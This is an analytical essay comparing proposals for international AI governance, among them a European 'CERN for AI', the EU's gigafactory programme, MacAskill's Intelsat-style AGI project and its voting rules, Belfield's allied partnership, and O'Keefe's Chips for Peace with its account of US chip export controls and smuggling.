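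Membership would have two levels. Full members would pay more, vote, and get access to the most sensitive work. The first full members would be countries in the European Economic Area plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would take part only in less sensitive research. The board could suspend or expel a country that passed technology to outsiders. Security would also have two levels. Universities and companies across Europe could do the less sensitive work, while research with military uses would almost always stay with in-house teams at a secure site. Several countries could therefore host part of the institution without weakening the protection of its most dangerous models.

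The institution would publish the weights of its early models and license more dangerous models to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell only access.

The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of one of its founding treaties. This form is attractive because it can be set up quickly. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. According to an informal history by Seifert, CERN took about four and a half years from the first public proposal to full ratification. But EuroHPC restricted its own hiring and had reached only 36 staff by the end of 2023. An AI laboratory with the same restrictions couldn't compete for researchers.

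Seifert also argues that American support was important to CERN, and that the United States gave it partly because a shared laboratory without reactors would tie West Germany into Europe and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He calls this account a patchwork of inferences, but if he is right, CERN served American interests, and a European rival to American AI companies would not obviously serve them.

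### What the EU has funded

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. Of this, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", big data centres for training and running AI models. She also said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI.

The Commission didn't open bidding for the gigafactories until 30 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* describes up to seven sites, funded by up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. Eighteen member states signed up. According to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*, the Commission had originally planned €20 billion of public money, twice the current maximum.

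The EU's own share works out as follows:

| Type of site | Number | First phase, per site | Second phase, per site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Large | up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

National governments would match the EU's €5 billion. But only €1 billion of the EU's money is for the first phase, and Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that no more is available yet. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which politicians haven't agreed on. A company that bids now therefore risks not getting funding for the second phase, in which it would have to expand its chip capacity severalfold.

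Early interest was high, with 77 proposals submitted in response to an informal call, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Since then, bidders have begun to doubt the business case. Fakti.bg cites industry experts who say that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules require an even split between training models and running them, but the experts put demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* names several telecoms groups that are bidding or considering a bid, and describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics.

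The timetable has also slipped. The call was due to close on 12 November, but in late November the Commission extended the deadline for large sites again, to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bids for medium-sized sites are due on 4 February 2027. The Commission hopes construction will start in 2027, and winners have up to 18 months after signing to begin operating. The first sites may therefore not open until 2028, after the date when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers.

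The gigafactories would cost about as much as the institution that Petropoulos and colleagues designed, but they would have no joint research staff, no shared safety plan and no board deciding which models to train. The Commission estimates a cost of at least €4–5 billion per site, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), and wants a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Private consortia would build the data centres, and public bodies would buy time on them. The sites might later be useful to a European laboratory, as the Genesis Mission's computers might be to an American one.

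The gigafactories also wouldn't make Europe independent. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that their chips would still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent to secure chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, so the US government could still restrict the programme's most important supply.

The EU's other candidate is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is meant to help scientists in every field use AI. This is a different meaning of "CERN for AI", since better tools for chemists and biologists don't require a frontier developer. The EU's science advisers had recommended such an institute. A Commission source told Science|Business that the most plausible route was a pilot within Horizon Europe, the EU's existing research programme, that would expand from 2028.

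The Centre for Future Generations links the slow adoption of AI in European science to a deeper problem, the lack of trustworthy European models. Its paper *The RAISE trilemma* warns that without focus, RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once". The Centre wants an independent institution with a central hub for fundamental AI research and a network of programmes around Europe, a design close to its original blueprint.

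Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of taking the popular name "CERN for AI" and changing its meaning. Under its earlier name, Claire, the confederation had joined a robotics association in asking for €100 billion over six years. Hoos and Irgens say the gigafactories are a series of supercomputers and the AI-for-science programme is largely a bundle of research grants. Neither has a founding treaty, guaranteed long-term funding or a single place where scientists from across Europe work together. They want a group of willing countries to set up a real CERN for AI without waiting for the Commission.

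The critics are right that "CERN" is the wrong name for seven commercial data centres. Their complaint also applies partly to the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, which would accept industry money and use an EU legal form instead of a treaty. But copying CERN more closely would take longer, and the critics' main argument is about European sovereignty. A well-designed laboratory could meet that goal and still do little to make American or Chinese AI safer.

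### A laboratory or an inspection agency?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks think all these plans are a distraction. They would put the effort into an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check nuclear material. They believe AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research.

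These critics therefore see a problem with each version of CERN for AI. Merging the leading companies and pausing development would help, but they don't expect the companies' leaders to agree. A new European laboratory is politically realistic, but it would probably stay generations behind the frontier unless everyone else paused. A safety laboratory with no power over companies wouldn't change the companies' incentives. The critics want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create an agency to verify that developers comply.

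They take this order from other treaties. Countries signed a general convention on the ozone layer before they agreed on detailed limits in the Montreal Protocol, and the EU passed its AI Act before officials had set every technical threshold. The nuclear precedent fits less well, since it shows that an agency can come first and gain stronger powers later. The IAEA began work in 1957, but countries didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it much of its present role, until 1968.

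The heads of the leading companies have also shown some interest in inspection. At a summit in India in 2026, Hassabis and Sam Altman both called for an international body like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei called for red lines with enforcement. Hassabis has therefore spoken in favour of both institutions, which are compatible. A plan from the Future of Life Institute (2024) combines them. Countries could import large numbers of AI chips only if they made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices, and an inspection agency would check that they kept it. Frontier training would take place in one joint laboratory, which would share its models with members under the agency's supervision. The laboratory would give countries a reason to accept inspection, and the agency would stop them from taking the laboratory's benefits while secretly competing with it.

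Combining the two is harder than doing either alone, because it requires both a merger and a system of enforcement. If governments have to choose, the critics who favor inspection have the stronger case on safety, since a laboratory can't restrain developers who stay outside it. But a few willing countries can found a laboratory, while an inspection agency would achieve little without the United States and China, which is probably why European politicians keep returning to the idea of a laboratory.

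## Allied projects: Intelsat for AGI and a public-private partnership

A European laboratory would start well behind the American companies. An allied project would avoid this by putting the United States at its centre and giving partner countries a share of the costs, the profits and perhaps the decisions. Aschenbrenner's inner tier of allies was a rough version of this idea. Of the two most detailed plans, one is modelled on Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, and the other on the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet.

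### The original Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone, but it chose to work with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill, explains why. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and a worldwide system offered a quick victory. It also wanted to gain influence in developing countries and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that would mostly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with a few directors chosen by the president, to set up the system with other countries.

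The partners signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 members and gives the United States 61 votes out of 100. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the listed votes add up to 100 only if it is 61.)

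The United States could carry an ordinary decision alone. For 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members hadn't settled some of these matters within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5, and the United States could go ahead with those three countries and no Europeans. Later members could together take no more than 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6%, which is 83% of its original 61%.

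In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and completed its global system in 1969. The system allowed 500 million people to watch that year's moon landing, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

The allies accepted American control partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971), which took effect in February 1973, reduced that control. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. Even with 40%, the United States could no longer pass anything alone, and it could block a decision only if at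 least three other governors joined it. A new assembly gave each country one vote, and Comsat had to stop managing the system after six years.

By 1996 Comsat's share of Intelsat had fallen to 19%, according to GAO, though it was still the largest. The United States kept other kinds of influence. A U.S. Senate report describes a bill to withhold direct access to the American market until Intelsat privatised, which it did in 2001.

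Intelsat also gradually lost its monopoly. The permanent agreement still aimed at a single global system, but a member that wanted a separate one only had to consult the others first, and their recommendations weren't binding. Domestic systems began competing with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. The agreement also exempted satellites used solely for national security. A similar exemption would undermine an AGI monopoly, because a general-purpose model trained for the military could do almost anything a civilian one could.

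### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill proposed a plan based on the precedent in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He calls its details "almost certainly off-base", but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise and would be useful if political opinion suddenly changed. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

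The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. Other countries and large companies could buy shares and join later. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization.

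The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AI. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would accept that to gain a lead big enough for the project to stop and start as needed. He expects even a few months' pause during an intelligence explosion to be very valuable, partly because AI researchers could by then do much of the safety work.

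Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only with the project's permission, and only under oversight to check that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, and a training run of that size would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for most of a year. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

A country that stayed outside would be in good standing if it verifiably kept to the same limit and didn't attack members. It could then buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% in return for giving up independent frontier training. China could also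 join and buy more equity. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

### The voting arithmetic

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would together hold 15%, and 10% would go to countries in good standing. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Voting power would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote.

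The United States could make any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company develops the AI, what values and limits it must have, when to deploy it, and any change to the treaty. On paper, the United States would need nearly all of its allies for these decisions, because it and all the other founders would together hold only 67% of the votes.

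This assumes that all 100 points count, whoever holds them. If points that carry no vote drop out of the total, the American share rises:

| Shares sold | Points with votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 77 | 67.5% |
| 22 to companies, 1 to countries | 78 | 66.7% |
| 13 to companies, 10 to countries | 87 | 59.8% |
| All 23 to countries | 100 | 52.0% |

The United States would therefore have two-thirds of the votes by itself from the first day, and would keep them until other countries had bought more than one point. The plan doesn't make clear whether countries in good standing but outside the project could vote their 10%. If they couldn't, other countries would have to buy more than 11 points. So American officials would have a reason to prefer selling to companies.

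As a safeguard against this, MacAskill's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The Five Eyes alone would be one country short, and the four chip-supply countries could together block a decision. But the draft treaty in his appendix omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Under the draft as written, the United States alone could choose the AI's values, decide when to deploy it and amend the treaty, while its allies would be investors with little formal power.

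The founders' rule is therefore much more important than the exact percentages, and it should be in the treaty. Intelsat's interim rule would also have avoided the problem, because it required a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member, and selling non-voting shares could not have changed that requirement.

The list of major decisions doesn't include permission to train above 10^27 FLOP outside the project, or changes to that limit. If these are ordinary decisions, the United States could use its 52% to approve a separate American project even with the founders' rule, which is what the other founders would be joining to prevent.

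The draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, like the 1964 agreement. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat's European members could safely wait because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. During an intelligence explosion the lead might grow instead, and a promise to renegotiate five years after AGI would be worth much less. Hadshar and MacAskill recognise in Forethought's 2025 study that the United States might be less willing to trade away its later influence as it grew more dominant.

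### Kill switches and divided weights

Voting rules only help if the United States obeys them. MacAskill worries that the country might take over the data centres once they had produced AGI, and that the first country to control superintelligence could become a de facto world government. He also proposes physical checks, with half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries, and access to kill switches for the data centres for the leaders of every founding country.

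The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the plan. Just as two points fix a straight line, six points fix a polynomial curve of degree five or less. The project would choose a curve that crossed the vertical axis at a height equal to the decryption key, then give each founder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five could learn nothing about it, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits their points.

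This would protect weights in storage. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the building and the chips might then be able to copy it. Protected chips could help, though Brundage warns that today's can't hold a full-size frontier model. Since half of the data centres would be on American soil, the United States might be able to seize a working model without asking anyone for a key. The United States would face a risk too, because six of the eight other founders could decrypt the weights without its consent, and they would have half of the compute to run them on.

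The kill switches have a similar weakness. If any founder could use one alone, a single small country could stop the whole project, perhaps by mistake or as a bargaining tactic. If several had to agree to use one, the United States might secure the data centres before they agreed. MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse the switches, and offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

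The strength of that version depends on how the founders divide the chips. The allies could destroy half of them if ownership followed location, but only 15 out of every 67, or about 22%, if it followed the founders' equity. Losing half of its chips would slow down a country that had seized AGI, but losing 22% probably wouldn't deter it. The draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the divided weights.

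### Why the United States might agree

MacAskill thinks the United States would get a monopoly that it largely controlled, with other countries helping to pay for it. The equity for countries in good standing appears to be free, so the holders of the other 90% would cover the whole cost. The United States, with 52% of the equity, would pay 52/90 of it, or about 58%. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If investors bought all the shares on offer, the United States would save about $420 billion on such a run. This saving is a strong argument against a purely national project, but a weaker one against leaving AI to the companies, which already raise huge sums at no cost to the government.

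Allies could also promise priority access to chips, expand production, and refuse to supply countries that weren't in good standing. Recruitment might be easier for a joint project, because some foreign researchers would be uneasy about making the United States dominant. Some American researchers might be too, especially under a president they disliked.

MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make:

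- refusing to sell the United States chips or chipmaking machines, or selling them to China instead
- forbidding their citizens to work on American AI projects
- closing their markets to American AI
- building a rival, an "Airbus for AGI"
- cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, or even war.

The threat to restrict chip supply is the most serious, because nobody else could replace ASML's machines. But an embargo on new machines would take effect slowly. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, and they matter more the less time remains before AGI. The founding group also lacks Taiwan, whose chip production would be the strongest source of leverage. Selling to China instead would strengthen the rival that Japan and South Korea rely on the United States to deter.

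Britain, France, Germany and Spain created Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly on airliners. It now has most of the market, but getting there took decades. In the 1960s European governments also considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. The delays to the EU's gigafactories suggest that an Airbus for AGI would be late too.

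Military threats from allies are very hard to believe today. MacAskill agrees that many of these demands seem very unlikely now, but he argues that governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that a country without it might lose all its power. He also argues that the threats needn't be very credible, because he is asking so little of the United States.

That is true of the voting shares but not of the kill switches or the divided weights, which would stop the United States from acting alone when it most wanted to. A plan that leaves them out is easy for an American president to accept but does little to restrain one. To get them included, allies would need real leverage, and they would have to use it before the United States had the chips and models it needed. MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with Washington.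 That is sensible, because European countries got better terms from Intelsat by negotiating together.

Allies have a clearer reason to join. Their likely alternative is an American AGI they have no control over. Even a weak vote, together with a share of the profits and access to the technology, would be better.

MacAskill has become less sure that any international project is desirable. He explains in a footnote to the newsletter edition that he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence against the first, although a doubling in speed is still far from an explosion. Lifland and colleagues are pessimistic about alignment, which counts against the second. MacAskill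 doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research.

### Belfield's allied partnership

The other plan gives allies less formal power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four linked institutions. He finished the paper in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. The institutions are:

1. National regulation of the largest training runs, starting with risk assessments and perhaps leading to government approval before a run begins.
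2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectors, to bring national rules into line and check that countries enforce them.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without certified rules couldn't import the most advanced chips.
4. A US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership, which would carry out frontier training for the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies.

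Access to chips is the main incentive for joining all four. The first three could work without the fourth and would leave development with private companies.

Belfield argues for the partnership by ranking it against a private project and a national one on seven properties. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race, and resisting misuse. It comes second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility.

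He argues against leaving AGI to companies because they would be making decisions for all of humanity, with no guarantee that they would share the benefits. Competition and investors push them to release products quickly, and they don't suffer all of the harm if something goes wrong. He also noted in 2024 that none of them could reliably defend against criminal gangs or disloyal staff, let alone a hostile state.

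A national project could have the best security, but it would concentrate power in one government, which might use AI to undermine democracy at home. It would also alarm other states. Belfield thinks a rival that couldn't win the race would have to accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten escalation. He expects a joint project to alarm rivals less, because a president would struggle to plan a surprise attack without allies and companies finding out. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run was due and how much compute it would use, and they could share some of this information with rivals.

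These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and the one on peacefulness is open to doubt. He would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, and would keep advanced chips from it. Chinese leaders might find a coalition of nearly every advanced economy more threatening than the United States alone, even if the coalition was less likely to attack by surprise. Belfield accepts that adversaries could feel threatened, but hopes that inspections and arms control agreements would reassure them. MacAskill, unlike Belfield, would invite China to buy shares.

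The partnership resembles the F-35 programme, in which a single American company leads, firms from allied countries act as subcontractors, and countries that pay more get more technology and earlier access. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs. He considers giving each country a vote, requiring consensus, or weighting votes by contributions, but thinks all three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners. If the United States held 52% of the votes, as MacAskill proposes, the other countries couldn't outvote it, though major decisions could still end in gridlock.

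The partners in Belfield's proposal could influence the project by complaining or by leaving. This would give them power while the project still needed their money, chips and researchers. They would have much less afterwards, because the data centres would be in the United States under American guard, and a country that left would have no model to take with it. Belfield's claim that the partnership would resist misuse is therefore much stronger for the early stages than for after it had built AGI.

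Belfield thinks that if the United States refused to include its allies, they could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But East Asian allies depend on American protection against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace it. He regards an allied project without the United States as a distant second best that might still be useful in negotiations.

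The partnership would grow in five phases. First, the members would agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance. Second, they would use those chips to train one frontier model. Third, if that went well, they would build a bigger cluster for each new generation, roughly every one to two years. Fourth, they would bring in the remaining private and national projects. Fifth, they would negotiate monitoring agreements with adversaries.

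Belfield wouldn't ban outside training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time to nobody else. After using the chips for training, the partnership would pass them on to licensed companies and public bodies, which would run its models for customers. Outside companies could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's. The partnership's priority access to chips would have much the same effect as MacAskill's limit but would be less exact, because an outsider with enough older chips could still do a very large training run.

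Both plans could come too late. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or even decades to build, and his partnership would absorb its competitors only after training at least one generation of models. Intelsat was negotiated quickly, but it still took two years to get from an act of Congress to an interim agreement, even though the United States was in a hurry and had almost all the technology. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, an allied project that started negotiating now would have to take over powerful models that the companies had already built. The companies and the US government would then need allies much less than either plan assumes.

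## Chips for Peace: coordinating states through the chip supply

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would leave frontier AI models with the companies that built them, whereas an allied project would have to take those models over. Companies would continue developing frontier AI under their own governments' laws, without competition from a central laboratory. Governments would hold one another to common rules by controlling who can get advanced chips. The plan is close to Belfield's first three institutions without his partnership.

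Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks Chips for Peace works best if private companies do most of the building and their governments regulate them rigorously and in good faith. He admits that both conditions may fail.

### Three commitments

Members would first agree to regulate frontier AI at home. The standards would cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon or an agent that its operators can't control. Regulators would find developers by monitoring cloud companies' largest customers, so almost no one else would be affected. They would then test models for specific dangerous capabilities before release. Models with these capabilities might need safeguards or tighter restrictions, while the agreement wouldn't cover models without them.

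Testing a model just before release may be too late, because the company can already use it internally to speed up AI research. The commitment O'Keefe proposes covers development as well as release, so member states could require earlier tests, but he doesn't specify what the standards should contain.

The second commitment would require the countries that gain most from AI to share the benefits with others, especially poorer ones. They could subsidise access to models, help adapt the models to local needs, or provide computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead the drafting of these terms, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

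Finally, members would work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. They would protect model weights from theft and control chip exports, and they might build limits into the chips.

The commitments depend on one another. The shared benefits compensate countries for the burden of regulation. If outsiders could get chips, a country could reject the rules and attract developers who want to escape them, which would tempt other countries to relax their own rules. Denying chips to outsiders prevents this. But if members didn't share the benefits, outsiders would have a strong reason to build their own chips. And if members didn't regulate AI at home, denying chips to others would look like an attempt by rich countries to keep AI for themselves.

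### How the chip supply becomes a lever

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the supply chain's value. The table combines his account with Ryan Fedasiuk's in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026).

| Link | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Chip design | United States, above all Nvidia |
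| Manufacture | Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips; Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) are its only major competitors |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea |
| Specialty chemicals | Japan |
| Other equipment, wafers and intellectual property | Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain |
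| The largest cloud services | United States: Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta |

Suppose a country refused to regulate its developers. To shut it out, members would have to:

1. refuse export licences for AI chips, so that its data centres couldn't grow;
2. refuse it chipmaking machines and parts, so that it couldn't make its own;
3. stop cloud companies from renting it large amounts of compute, so that it couldn't use chips in another country;
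4. keep the weights of dangerous models from it, so that it couldn't skip training altogether.

If members left out any of these steps, the country could get around the others. Even all four would take effect slowly compared with the pace METR found at Anthropic. If chips last about four years, a country that had bought the same number every year would lose only about a quarter of its stock in the first year.

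O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Instead, states would negotiate common standards and write them into their own laws. His models are the nuclear safety standards of the IAEA and the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections, and members would also review one another, as they do in both those bodies. Powerful members, such as the United States, would use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to find and correct failures. A country that still didn't comply would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

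This would be hardest to apply to the United States, because the countries that would have to withhold supplies depend on it for their defence.

### The Cold War precedent

O'Keefe expects the scheme to resemble a new version of COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, at first. The United States and its allies used COCOM to agree on which strategic goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and each government enforced the list through its own export licences. COCOM ended in 1994, after the Cold War, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it.

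The resemblance is closest in how exclusion depends on allies. If the United States stopped selling a machine and an ally continued, the target would lose little and the American manufacturer would lose a customer. O'Keefe thinks allies may therefore want formal procedures that restrain the more powerful members from acting alone.

COCOM was a much simpler agreement, though. Its members withheld goods from known adversaries and didn't have to change how they regulated the same technology at home. Chips for Peace would be open to most states that followed its rules, so its members would have to judge one another's conduct continually. A country could also stop being a member and keep whatever it had received.

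### Objections

The comparison with nuclear controls is weakest on the material being controlled. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Refusing chips to a country also hurts businesses and scientists who have no plans to build frontier AI. Members could reduce this harm by selling chips in small numbers or offering access to finished models, but they would have to decide which uses were harmless.

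He also concedes that nobody knows whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Special hardware might prove how a chip had been used without revealing all of its owner's secrets, but nobody knows how well it would resist tampering by a determined state. Without such hardware, inspectors would struggle, as MAGIC's would, to tell what a data centre was computing.

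A country might also join, collect the benefits and leave. O'Keefe proposes designing benefits that help a country only while it remains a member. For example, the other members could cut off its access to a model running on their own computers, but they couldn't take back chips or weights already in the country. However, benefits that can be withdrawn keep recipients dependent, and poorer countries may want their own computing power to avoid that. O'Keefe says that solving this problem may be crucial to the plan, and he doesn't claim to have solved it.

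Chips for Peace is least convincing in answering the objection that states may regulate their own AI developers too leniently. A government might protect its leading companies for national security reasons, and might be even more reluctant to regulate its own AI programme. A national project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicts would therefore undermine Chips for Peace, because the government responsible for enforcing the rules would also be the largest developer.

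*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a sympathetic response in Harvard's JOLT Digest, asks what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology, which others might exploit without giving anything back, or even use against it. It also warns that excluded countries might develop their own chip supply and form a rival bloc, so it recommends inviting countries that could do this, even if they aren't like-minded. The obvious candidate is China, whose membership O'Keefe leaves open. The advice seems right if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be hard to accept for American politicians who support chip controls mainly to stay ahead of China.

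### Licensed sales to China

The United States first imposed sweeping limits on chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world under its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. That May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce it, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

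In late 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an advanced chip but not its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. These conditions protect American supply and guard against misuse by the wrong customers, but they don't require the buyer to develop AI safely, as O'Keefe's proposal would.

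US officials approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. If they had all arrived and worked together as well as the same number of H100s, they could have completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 33 days. MacAskill's project would start requiring permission for training runs at that size.

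Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that China had received only a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At roughly $30,000 each, about what an H100 cost in 2025, that would be some 80,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, including ones the government had approved.

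The episode supports O'Keefe's worry about lenient governments. The US government takes 25% of the revenue from these sales, which would be about $600 million for that quarter. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

### Smuggled and rented chips

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was smuggling Nvidia chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed it was happening. The Los Angeles Times article *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) quotes him describing "sources of leakages" in a vast supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to cloud companies and data centres, so a diverted chip may have changed hands several times.

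Senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities have been investigating for more than two years. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but had put the company on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

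Nobody knows the full amount of smuggling, but in March prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. That is roughly the value of Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in its best quarter.

Nvidia has built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but has opposed a law to require it. Such a check would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't show what a chip was computing, so it would solve only part of O'Keefe's verification problem.

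Chinese companies could also avoid the controls without smuggling. They weren't allowed to buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them legally in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

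The government restricted both practices in November with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires licences for chips going to the same four countries and Brazil, all of which have a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they report on their chips. A data centre anywhere also needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power, even if the chips are already installed.

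The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the rate used for MAGIC's limits, 750 H100s would take 39 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10^26. The rule should therefore stop Chinese companies from renting enough compute at one site to train a frontier model, while still allowing runs that MAGIC would forbid. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. Data centres will have to tell these apart from other work on the same chips, which is the difficulty O'Keefe saw in comparing chips with uranium.

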